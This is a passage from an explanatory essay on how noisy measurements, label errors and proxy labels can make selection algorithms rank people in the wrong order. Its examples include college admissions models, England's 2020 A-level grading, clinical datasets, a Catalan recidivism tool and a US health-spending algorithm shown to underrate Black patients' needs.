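Strong applicants from group B are at a disadvantage because they need a very high score, and a noisy test often fails to give them one. Someone from group B with a merit of 70 has about the same chance of being selected as someone from group A with a merit of 60. Weak applicants from group B benefit because the noise gives them a small chance of a very high score, whereas accurate testing would almost always show that a similar applicant from group A is average. In this example, applicants from group B have the better chance only below a merit of about 54.

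Garg and colleagues prove that such a dividing line always exists when a college admits fewer than half of its applicants and knows less about one group. They also prove that the disadvantage eventually disappears for extremely strong applicants, because even a noisy test identifies them. But in the example, a merit of 80 is three standard deviations above average, and a third of the people in group B with that merit are still not selected.

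The people admitted from group B also have lower average merit, 62.7 compared with 64.5 for group A. The college required the same expected merit from everyone, and strong applicants from group B had a much harder time getting in. Yet someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the college had favoured group B.

### Ranking by raw scores

If the college ignored group membership and ranked everyone by score, it would set the cut-off at about 67.7 to admit the same total number. It would then take 132 people from group B and only 57 from group A, the exact opposite of the earlier result. Noise spreads out group B's scores, so more of its members land at the top, and the college would no longer correct for that.

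Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that this happens whenever a decision maker ranks by raw scores and selects fewer than half of the candidates, if the groups differ only in the noise. If more than half are selected, the effects reverse. Noise produces extreme low scores as well as extreme high ones, so ranking by raw scores then rejects more of the noisier group. Ranking by best estimates rejects fewer of them, because their estimates are pulled closer to the average. For example, if the college admitted everyone with an estimate above 40, it would admit 94% of group B and 87% of group A.

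Using raw scores still leaves the strongest members of group B at a disadvantage. At a merit of 70, they have a 58% chance of admission, compared with 68% in group A. At a merit of 60, the chance is 27% in group B and 6% in group A. Group B gets most of the places, so counting places by group would not reveal the disadvantage for its strongest members.

The average merit of the people admitted is 62.6 if the college selects by raw scores and 64.0 if it selects by best estimates. If it instead took the top 94 or 95 scorers from each group, the average would be 63.6. This fits the general result of Emelianov and colleagues that, in this setting, equal selection rates raise the quality of a selection by raw scores but lower that of a selection by best estimates. A regulator considering a quota therefore needs to know which kind of selection is in use.

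It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a decision uses raw scores or estimates pulled toward group averages. A college that ranks applicants by one standardised test uses raw scores. An employer who trains a model on many features may get estimates pulled toward group averages without anyone having programmed this, since the features can reveal the group. Patty and Penn point out that American employers cannot legally treat applicants differently because of their sex, so an employer who openly used a separate formula for women would risk breaking the law.

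### Adding or dropping a test

If unequal information causes the problem, the natural response is to get better information about group B. Supporters of standardised admissions tests make roughly this argument. Colleges know the grading habits and letter writers of privileged schools, but a test gives them comparable evidence about a student from a school they don't know. Garg and colleagues quote a University of California report which found that test scores predict better for under-represented groups.

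A new test can narrow the gap between the groups even if it is equally accurate for both. Suppose the college in the example, which admits by best estimates, adds a second test with a typical error of 10 points for both groups. The reliability of the combined evidence rises only from 0.80 to 0.83 in group A, because the college already knew a lot about those applicants, but it rises from 0.40 to 0.63 in group B. With the same total number of places, group B gets 79 instead of 57.

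But some students never take the test. Garg and colleagues cite research by Joshua Hyman finding that for every ten poor students who get a college-ready score on the SAT or ACT, the main American admissions tests, another five would get one if they took a test but take neither. A college that requires a test score loses these students as applicants, however strong they are.

In the example, if everyone in group A but only two-thirds of group B could take the new test, requiring it would give group B 62 places, slightly more than without the test. If only half of group B could take it, the group would get 52 places, fewer than without the test. Group B breaks even when about 58% of its members can take the test. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, but where it falls depends on how informative the rest of the application is. Their simulations with data from the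 University of Texas at Austin include realistic cases in which dropping the test improves both the academic merit and the diversity of the admitted class, and others in which it worsens both.

### When reviewers never get to a group

Many institutions use a model only to decide whose application a person should read first. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) shows that this practice can shut out a whole group, even though it seems safer because a human reviewer can correct the model's mistakes.

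In one example, 12,000 people apply for 500 college places. The model has plenty of data about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little data about the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them a 10% chance. These probabilities are calibrated, so the expected number of qualified applicants is 990 in the majority (900 + 90) and 200 in the minority. The groups are therefore almost equally qualified, at 9.9% and 10%.

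The reviewers start at the top of the list, where nine out of ten applicants are qualified, so they fill the 500 places after reading about 556 applications. All of these come from the majority, so none of the 200 qualified minority applicants has a chance of a place. If the college instead drew 500 names at random from all 1,190 qualified applicants, about 84 would be from the minority.

If the reviewers judge every application correctly, as Rastogi and Joachims assume, everyone admitted is qualified. Admissions then involve no reversals, only unequal treatment of equally qualified people. The reviews do involve reversals, because about 56 unqualified majority applicants get one and the 200 qualified minority applicants do not. If the college skipped the reviews and admitted the first 500 names, about 50 unqualified people would each get in ahead of the 200 qualified minority applicants,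 producing about 10,000 reversals.

Rastogi and Joachims call the underlying problem disparate uncertainty: a model's probabilities are close to 0% or 100% for one group and closer to the middle, or all alike, for another. A lack of past data or missing features can cause it. For example, minority applicants more often attend schools without Advanced Placement classes, the college-level courses whose grades help American colleges judge applicants. Without those grades, even a statistically ideal model will give vague predictions about these applicants.

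Sorting applicants by their probability of being qualified still lets the college fill its places with the fewest reviews. Only one in ten minority applications that a reviewer opens comes from a qualified person. Any remedy, such as the Equal-Opportunity Ranking that Rastogi and Joachims propose, therefore requires some extra reviewing.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. These included A levels, the subject exams that English students take at about 18 and universities use to award places. The government asked Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to arrange grades without exams and to keep the results broadly in line with previous years. Ofqual's method relied so heavily on each school's past results that they could override the evidence about a student.

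According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers submitted two judgments about each student in each subject: the grade the student would most likely have got in the exam, and the student's rank among the school's candidates.

According to an Ofqual factsheet, exam boards then looked up what share of the school's past students had got each grade in the subject. They adjusted these shares if the current students had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors. Then they gave out grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, from the top down, to match the predicted shares. Ofqual also decided not to project any trend of improvement, so a school that had been improving every year got no credit for it.

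Suppose 5% of past chemistry students at one school got an A, and 50% did at another. Each school has 20 students this year, whose earlier results are similar to those of past students, so the first school gets one A and the second gets ten. If three students at the first school would have earned an A in the exam, two of them get a lower grade. At the second school, the student ranked tenth gets an A even if they would have earned a B in the exam. In that case, the two students denied an A have worse grades than someone with less merit.

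A brilliant student's earlier results could slightly raise the school's predicted share of A's, but any extra A went to the next student in the ranking. In the test example, a score of 65 still moved the estimate from 50 to 56. Under Ofqual's method, the grade a teacher proposed for a student in a large class had no such effect, because only the student's rank counted.

The method lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers submitted in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual reports that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of what teachers submitted, so most of these changes were small, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

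A lowered grade may still have been accurate. If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of A*s, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted what their students would do on a good day. Many students would therefore have got the lower grade in an exam too, but nobody can say how many because the exams never took place.

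Ofqual had serious reasons for adjusting the grades. In a written statement to Parliament's education committee, Ofqual (2020) said that teachers vary considerably in how generously they grade, and that relying on their grades alone might worsen the disadvantage of poorer students. Without an adjustment, a student with a strict teacher could lose a place to a weaker student with a generous one, which is also a reversal. Research also suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of the adjustment.

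No statistical model could reliably predict results for small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past entries. Since teachers tended to grade optimistically, students in small classes did better. Ofqual acknowledged that this helped private schools in particular and disadvantaged larger schools and colleges, but said it could find no solution. It still considered the adjustment preferable because, overall, the adjustment reduced private schools' relative advantage.

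Ofqual's own checks looked reassuring. When it tested the method on 2019 data, the predictions were accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with small entries. It also found no evidence of bias against demographic or socio-economic groups. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the methods used across the United Kingdom, likewise reports that gaps between groups did not widen.

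But the review also found that regulators had checked few individual results before releasing them and had left errors to the appeals process. Averages for large groups can stay the same while many people within them get the wrong grade. Ofqual knew that bright students at schools with weak records were at risk. It estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, but it could not tell in advance which ones to change. With about 733,000 A-level entries, as in 2019, 0.2% would be almost 1,500 grades, not counting ordinary errors of one grade.

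Students got their results on 13 August. Four days later, Ofqual's chair announced that they would receive either their teachers' grade or the adjusted one, whichever was higher (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*). Taylor said that the adjusted grades had caused anguish and damaged public confidence, and that appeals would burden schools and leave students uncertain.

In the later statement to Parliament, Ofqual added that students would not accept losing a university place because of rankings and predictions without ever having had a chance to sit the exam. Autumn exams were supposed to give them that chance, but they came too late for many to keep their places. Ofqual maintained that the method was sound in principle and had worked as intended, and that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable.

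The Office for Statistics Regulation put more emphasis on choices the regulators could have made differently. It thought they had not fully explained the uncertainty in the grades and should have looked into the predictable cases where a grade differed greatly from the teacher's. Better checks might have caught some of the worst errors, but they could not have supplied the missing exam results. Switching to the higher of the two grades stopped schools' past results from lowering students' grades. But it also let generous teachers raise their students' grades above those of equally good students elsewhere, which Ofqual had set out to prevent.

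## Random errors in training labels

Small samples and vague features cause reversals even when every past record is correct, but many records contain errors. A supervisor may confuse two employees, a clerk may type a 2 for a 4, and a medical test may miss a disease. A model trained on such records learns to predict the recorded outcomes of past candidates, which can differ from the true ones. Whether this makes the model rank new candidates in the wrong order depends on whose records are most likely to contain errors.

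### Four kinds of label noise

*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four models of label noise by what the chance of an error depends on.

| Noise model | The chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing, so it is the same for every record | A rapid COVID test with a fixed failure rate |
| By class | The true label | Chest X-rays, if radiologists misread one disease more often than another |
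| By group | The true label and the person's group | Diagnoses that doctors miss more often in one racial group |
| By individual case | The true label and all the person's features | Laboratory experiments that each have their own chance of a false result |

A firm's personnel files could contain all four kinds of noise. Typing errors are roughly uniform. If supervisors overlook good work more often than they excuse bad work, the noise depends on the employee's true class. If they overlook good work mainly among staff who work from home, the noise depends on group and comes close to a systematic error in the label. Noise can also depend on the individual. For example, an employee who had three managers in two years may have an unreliable review for reasons that apply to hardly anyone else.

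### When noise changes the order

Let η be a candidate's true chance of being qualified, given their features. Let *p1* be the probability that a qualified person's record wrongly says "unqualified", and *p0* the probability that an unqualified person's record wrongly says "qualified". A record can say "qualified" because the person is qualified and the record is correct, or because the person is unqualified and the record is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives the formula that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use as their starting point:

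noisy chance = η(1 − *p1*) + (1 − η)*p0*.

With enough data, a model trained on the records learns this noisy chance instead of η. The noisy chance equals *p0* + (1 − *p1* − *p0*)η. If the error rates are the same for all candidates and add up to less than one, the noisy chance rises with the true chance, so the candidates stay in the same order.

For example, flipping 20% of labels at random turns two candidates' true chances of 0.70 and 0.60 into 0.62 and 0.56. A cut-off at 0.5 still works, because a chance of exactly 0.5 does not change. But the gap between the candidates shrinks from ten percentage points to six, so detecting it equally reliably takes about three times as many records.

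Noise that depends on the true class also preserves the order of candidates, but it can move people across a cut-off. If supervisors rate 30% of good workers as bad and never rate a bad worker as good, the same two chances fall from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.49 and 0.42. An employer who fills a fixed number of places from the top still picks the right people. An employer who hires everyone above 0.5 rejects both candidates, along with everyone else whose true chance is between 0.5 and about 0.71.

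Reversals start when error rates differ between candidates. Suppose candidate A has a true chance of 0.7 of being qualified and belongs to a group in which 30% of qualified people are recorded as unqualified. Candidate B has a true chance of 0.6 and belongs to a group whose records have no errors. The model scores A at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and B at 0.60, so a cut-off of 0.5 rejects A and accepts B. B also outranks everyone in A's group whose true chance is below about 0.86. If the two candidates' merits are independent, there is a 28% chance that only A is qualified and an 18% chance that only B is.

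If the employer knew the error rate, it could undo this reversal by dividing A's score by 0.7, which gives the original 0.70. An approximate error rate may not be enough, because an employer who believed that supervisors miss only 10% of good workers in A's group would raise the score only to 0.54 and still prefer B.

Label noise that varies from case to case can change how candidates rank, even if it affects qualified and unqualified people equally. For example, suppose one candidate has a 0.9 chance of being qualified and a 40% risk of a wrong label, while another has a 0.7 chance and a 5% risk. Their chances of being labelled qualified are then 0.58 and 0.68. Menon and colleagues prove that with such noise a cut-off of one half still classifies everyone correctly, but no other cut-off is guaranteed to. An employer who hires everyone above 0.5 would take both candidates, while one with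 a single job to fill would choose the second, who is weaker.

The order can also stay the same when people assign the labels by judgment. Menon and colleagues show that it does if errors are most common for borderline cases and become steadily rarer as cases become clearer, provided that the two error rates also satisfy a technical condition. They tested training with such errors on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, after removing the most ambiguous images. With 30% of the training labels wrong, a standard regression still classified 94% of new images correctly, and a method designed for this kind of error classified 96% correctly. With 45% wrong, the regression classified 69% correctly and the other method 81%.

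These guarantees assume plenty of data and a flexible model. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that even uniform noise can make some standard methods little better than guessing if they can use only weighted sums of the features.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

Knowing the error rate can be enough to correct a ranking, but it is not enough to identify whose record is wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues study this problem with a measure they call regret. For a person in the training data, regret is 1 if the model's prediction appears correct by the recorded label but is wrong by the true label, or appears wrong but is correct. Otherwise, regret is 0.

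When there are only two possible labels, a wrong label always reverses whether a prediction appears correct. So if a developer takes the records at face value, regret occurs exactly when the label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. A person's expected regret is therefore the probability that their label is wrong, given their recorded label and features. This probability is called the posterior noise rate.

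Nagaraj and colleagues illustrate what they call a "lottery of mistakes" with a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of cases. Out of 1,000 patients, 90 would correctly test positive, 10 would wrongly test negative and 900 would correctly test negative. Only 1% of labels are wrong, but all the errors are among the 910 patients who tested negative, and the test results don't show which 10 are wrong.

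A common way to deal with label noise is to correct for it on average. Suppose that 100 people in the training data are qualified, but 30 of them are recorded as unqualified. A method that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013 changes how much each record counts in training. Each of the 70 people recorded as qualified counts as about 1.43 qualified people and minus 0.43 unqualified ones. Together they count as 100 qualified people and minus 30 unqualified ones, and the minus 30 cancels the 30 wrong records. This corrects the totals without identifying any of the 30 people whose records are wrong.

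Nagaraj and colleagues prove that this correction is equivalent to training on the single most likely pattern of errors. That pattern is almost never the real one. If each of 100 labels independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the most likely pattern is that all of them are right, but the chance of that is only about 1 in 38,000.

### Retraining on labels that could have been true

Nagaraj and colleagues propose a way to find the predictions that deserve the least trust:

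1. Assume error rates and a share of truly positive cases, and use them to calculate the probability that each recorded label is wrong.
2. Flip labels at random with these probabilities to create one possible version of the true labels.
3. Discard the version if the share of flipped labels is far from what the error rates imply. By default, it may differ by up to a tenth, so if one would expect 10% of labels to flip, between 9% and 11% must do so.
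4. Train a model on this version.
5. Repeat the process many times. A person's ambiguity is the share of rounds in which the model's prediction differs from the label that the person had in that round.

In the disease example, every patient with a negative test has the same chance of a flip, about 1.1%, but patients differ in how well their features fit their label. If a patient tested negative but has all the symptoms, most of the retrained models will predict the disease, so the patient's ambiguity will be high. Nagaraj and colleagues show that ambiguity rises with the chance of a wrong label as long as the models are right more often than not. The procedure depends on assuming the right error rates in the first step.

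To measure the effects of noise, they took five clinical datasets, treated the existing labels as true, and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They then trained models with and without Natarajan's correction for the noise. The table gives the share of patients in the training data whose true label a logistic regression (a standard statistical model) predicted wrongly.

| Outcome | Patients | 5% flipped, ignored | 40% flipped, ignored | 40% flipped, corrected |
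|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care after cardiogenic shock (eICU database) | 3,456 | 24.4% | 41.0% | 24.3% |
| The same (MIMIC-III database) | 15,254 | 20.8% | 34.9% | 20.1% |
| Death within five years of a lung cancer diagnosis | 62,916 | 31.7% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| Death in intensive care, any cause | 20,334 | 19.5% | 33.2% | 19.4% |
| Survival of seriously ill patients | 9,696 | 33.1% | 44.2% | 33.9% |

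The correction worked well on average. Even with 40% of positive labels flipped, it brought the error rate back to about the level seen with 5% flipped. It helped less consistently with neural networks, and in one case with 20% noise it slightly raised the error rate.

With 40% noise, regret was between 19.5% and 19.8% in every dataset, with or without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definition, since about half the patients had positive labels and flipping 40% of those makes about 20% of all labels wrong. But the correction did change which mistakes went unnoticed. Of every 1,000 lung cancer patients, 197 had a wrong label. Without the correction, about 164 of them got a wrong prediction that looked right, and 33 got a right prediction that looked wrong. With the correction, about 72 got a wrong prediction that looked right, and 125 got a right prediction that looked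 wrong.

Nagaraj and colleagues also report that more than half of all patients were exposed to the lottery even when the noise was only 5%. This figure can overstate the risk to each patient because it counts everyone whose label has any chance of being wrong. A patient with a negative label had about a 5% chance of a wrong label at 5% noise, and about a 28% chance at 40% noise.

The experiments show the effect of a given amount of noise, but cannot show how much noise clinical records contain. Deaths are among the more reliable entries in a medical record, and the researchers knew the error rate because they created the errors themselves. A hospital or employer would have to estimate its error rate.

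### Equally accurate models, different predictions

The retraining procedure produces many models that can be about equally accurate overall but give the same person different predictions. This is called predictive multiplicity. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) cites a finding by Semenova and colleagues that, for a fixed number of records, more label noise increases both the number of models that perform about equally well and the differences between their predictions.

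Chance can affect a model's scores even when every label is correct. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying a loan either repays it or does not, and the records contain only that one result. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, use the variance of a person's score to measure how much it would change if chance had turned out differently for the people in the training data. In a simple case where *n* people share the same features and the same true chance *p*, and the model scores them using only their own group's outcomes, the variance is approximately *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

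Small groups therefore get less stable scores. Suppose a firm has records of 480 majority and 20 minority employees, and the true chance of good work is 70% for everyone in the majority and 80% for everyone in the minority. The majority's score will typically be off by about two percentage points and the minority's by about nine. In about one in seven possible sets of records, the minority gets the lower score, and the firm ranks all its minority applicants below majority applicants with less expected merit.

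George and colleagues estimated this instability for a model that predicts late payments, using Fannie Mae data on 13 million American mortgages. For 98% of the loans, the predicted chance of late payment would typically vary by less than one percentage point. The least stable prediction varied by about 15 points, and borrowers who had paid late were more likely to have unstable predictions. The researchers used the model's own probabilities to simulate other outcomes the loans could have had, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on the accuracy of the model.

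Larger differences appeared in a real admissions process. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to predict admission to a selective American university. One was trained on one year of applications and the other on two. Their accuracy was similar, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878 on one set of past applications. Both models then scored 19,545 new applicants from 1 to 10, with each score covering a tenth of the pool. The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

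The university showed admissions officers one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant. When the scores differed, seeing the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the margin of error still allows for a meaningful increase of up to about one point, or a quarter of the roughly 4% admission rate for these applicants when officers saw the lower score. The officers also read the applications and had no cut-off to apply. The choice of model would have mattered much more if the score alone had decided who got in.

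Other models agree far more often. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied prisoners in Catalonia, where prison staff have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on almost 70%. The models' feature weights varied widely, but their predictions differed mainly for people near the cut-off.

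Part of the contrast comes from how the two studies measure disagreement. In the admissions study, a move from the sixth decile of a pool to the seventh counts as a disagreement, while the Catalan models gave only yes/no predictions. Singh and Castillo also required their models to have similar error rates across groups and never to raise a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have made the models more alike.

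### What abstention and relabelling can repair

One response to unreliable predictions is to withhold them and leave those cases to a person. Nagaraj and colleagues tried this on the MIMIC-III patients with 20% noise. When they withheld predictions for the 40% of patients with the highest ambiguity, the error rate among the rest was 6.6% lower than when they used the model's ordinary confidence to choose whom to leave out. But calculating ambiguity requires a label, even an unreliable one, and a job applicant doesn't have one yet. An employer could instead check how often the retrained models' predictions for the applicant differ, which requires only the applicant's features.

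Abstaining when models disagree cannot prevent a mistake that all the models share. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on medical images. Models with the same design and the same type of image differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They disagreed on between 1.2% of images (for one design on blood cells) and 50% (for another on breast ultrasounds, which had only 546 training images). Making a prediction only when several models agreed generally improved accuracy and stability, but the models still agreed on the wrong answer for some chest X-rays.

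Someone also has to decide the cases on which a model abstains. If the models' predictions differ most for members of small groups, those people will more often have to wait for a human decision, which may be better or worse than the model's. A college with a fixed number of places cannot abstain from the final choice.

Singh and Castillo suggest a rule that avoids handing cases over by using whichever model gives the prisoner the lowest risk, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a typical single model, the rule reduced the share of non-reoffenders classed as high-risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders classed as low-risk from 17% to 31%. If merit means not reoffending, the share of reversed pairs, found by multiplying the two error rates, rose slightly from about 7% to 9%. The rule doesn't put people in a better order, so the case for it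 is that wrongly keeping someone in prison is worse than wrongly releasing someone.

Relabelling aims to correct the records themselves. Checking every record is impractical, so the usual approach is to look for suspicious ones. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes correcting labels that none of the good models can predict, because such labels can make models disagree about similar people. But an unusual label may be true. The record of an excellent employee who had poor grades can look identical to a record with a typing error, and changing the employee's label would train the model as if such people did not exist. It is safer to use the method to choose which records a person should check.

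Dropping suspicious records takes less work than checking them and carries the same danger, but it can still help when there is a lot of noise. In the MIMIC-III data with 40% noise, removing the most ambiguous fifth of the training records reduced errors on new patients by 14.9% compared with a standard way of choosing which records to remove.

Relabelling works best when existing records show the true outcome. In Catalonia, a person can leave prison and later return for a crime committed before the first sentence, so a return to prison does not always mean reoffending. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the justice department to turn the legal rules into a program that labels each release. They refined the program until its labels matched the researchers' own. This gave them 17,542 labelled releases, about 17 times as many as were used to build RisCanvi.

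Models trained on the new labels were much better at telling reoffenders from non-reoffenders. Their accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was about 70%, compared with 55% for RisCanvi and 50% for guessing. More checking of the files is unlikely to remove the remaining errors, because the features recorded before release do not determine what a person will do in the next five years.

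## Labels that stand in for merit

Checking records for mistakes does not help when they are accurate but measure something other than merit. A hospital's accounts can show exactly what it spent on each patient and still be a poor guide to who was ill. A proxy label such as spending has label bias if its errors in measuring merit systematically favour the same kinds of candidate. Label bias can reverse the order of candidates, whereas random errors that are equally likely for everyone leave it unchanged.

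### Why more data does not help

A model trained on a proxy learns the average value of the proxy among people with the same features. Its error as a predictor of merit has two parts:

prediction − average merit = (prediction − average proxy) + (average proxy − average merit).

More records shrink the first part and leave the second unchanged.

Suppose patients like A need $8,000 of care next year and get all of it. Patients like B need $10,000 of care but get only $7,500, because they live far from a clinic and struggle to take time off work. If a model's estimate of the difference in spending is typically off by $1,000, the model ranks A above B 69% of the time. With a hundred times as many records, the typical error falls to $100, and B, the sicker patient, almost never ranks first by chance.

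### Health spending in place of need

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so algorithms help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used algorithms. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

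The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

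Merit here means need for care. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

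The algorithm's scores were well calibrated to spending for both Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But spending was the wrong quantity to predict. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate predictions of spending underrated how sick they were. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

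Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in spending. Insured patients can still lack transport, childcare or time off work, and these obstacles affect poor people most. Patients' relationships with their doctors may also matter. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

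### What a different label changed

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This number comes from a simulation, not from a new algorithm. The researchers replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with less healthy Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

Each swap undoes a reversal, so the number of swaps shows how many reversals there were. But the simulation overstates what a better algorithm could do, because it uses illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model could have known for certain in advance. It also never brings in a very sick white patient from below the cut-off.

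A second experiment shows more realistically what a better label can achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data. The models differed only in their label, and none used race. The table describes the top 3% of patients by each model's scores in the remaining third of the data. Avoidable spending means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
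|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total spending to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also had about 40% more illness in total, for the same number of places. But the new label made predictions of spending less accurate, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

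Doctors had the final say over many patients, but they did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores. Filling the same number of places with the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2% and reached more than twice as much of the hospital's chronic illness. Eligibility rules that the simulations leave out may explain some of this gap.

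Even the better label, a count of chronic conditions, is a stand-in for merit. Ideally, the programme would take the patients who would benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the sickest. The count also depends on diagnosis, so it can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

### What happened after the study

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with spending, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer planned to include such improvements in a later version.

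Regulators reacted in the month the study appeared. GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identifies the seller as UnitedHealth Group and reports that New York's Department of Financial Services told the company to show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators objected specifically to using past spending to judge current patients.

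Later work has treated the case as a standard warning. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, asks the makers of health datasets to flag labels at high risk of bias, including proxies such as cost used in place of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes choosing between labels using a measure of how easily a model learns each group's data. With total costs as the label, high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though differences remained among lower-risk patients.

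### When an added feature makes predictions worse

Many institutions have no better label to switch to, but they can still choose which features the model uses. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that including every available feature can be a mistake when the label is biased. The usual advice is to include them all, on the theory that features that don't help will have no effect.

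Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *X* the features a model already uses and *Z* a feature one might add. Two models predict the proxy. The simple model's prediction, *S*, is the average of *Y′* among people with the same *X*. The complex model's prediction, *C*, is the average among people with the same *X* and *Z*. If one measures error by the average squared distance from the true outcome, the theorem amounts to

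error of *C* − error of *S* = E[Var(*C* | *X*)] − 2 E[Cov(*C*, *Y* | *X*)],

where E is an average over everyone, Var is a variance and Cov a covariance. The variance term measures how much the new feature moves predictions for people who otherwise look the same. The covariance term measures how far the true outcome moves with them.

To see why, write the complex prediction as the simple one plus a shift, *D*. The difference between the squared errors is then

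(*S* + *D* − *Y*)² − (*S* − *Y*)² = *D*² + 2*DS* − 2*DY*.

Among people with the same *X*, the shifts average zero and *S* is constant, so the middle term disappears. The average of *D*² is the variance in the theorem, and the average of *DY* is the covariance.

If the label is the true outcome, the covariance equals the variance and the difference can't be positive, so adding a feature never makes the model worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the same holds if the label is the true outcome plus independent random noise. But if the complex model's predictions are negatively correlated with the true outcome, or uncorrelated with it, the added feature makes the model worse.

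The rule is simpler when predictions change linearly with *Z*. *Z* should be left out if, among people with the same *X*, its relations to the proxy and to the true outcome have opposite signs. *Z* can also do harm when both relations are positive. If a unit of *Z* raises the proxy by *c* and the true outcome by *t*, adding *Z* changes the error in proportion to *c*(*c* − 2*t*). For example, a feature that raises the proxy by 10 points increases the error unless it raises the true outcome by at least 5.

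The data show only the relation with the proxy, so judging the relation with the true outcome requires knowing or assuming how the label was produced.

### Equal arrest records, different policing

American judges often use risk scores when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. The scores are supposed to estimate the risk that the defendant will commit another crime, but developers train them on later arrests or convictions. Arrests depend partly on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where Black people delivering drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people doing the same because police were concentrated in certain places.

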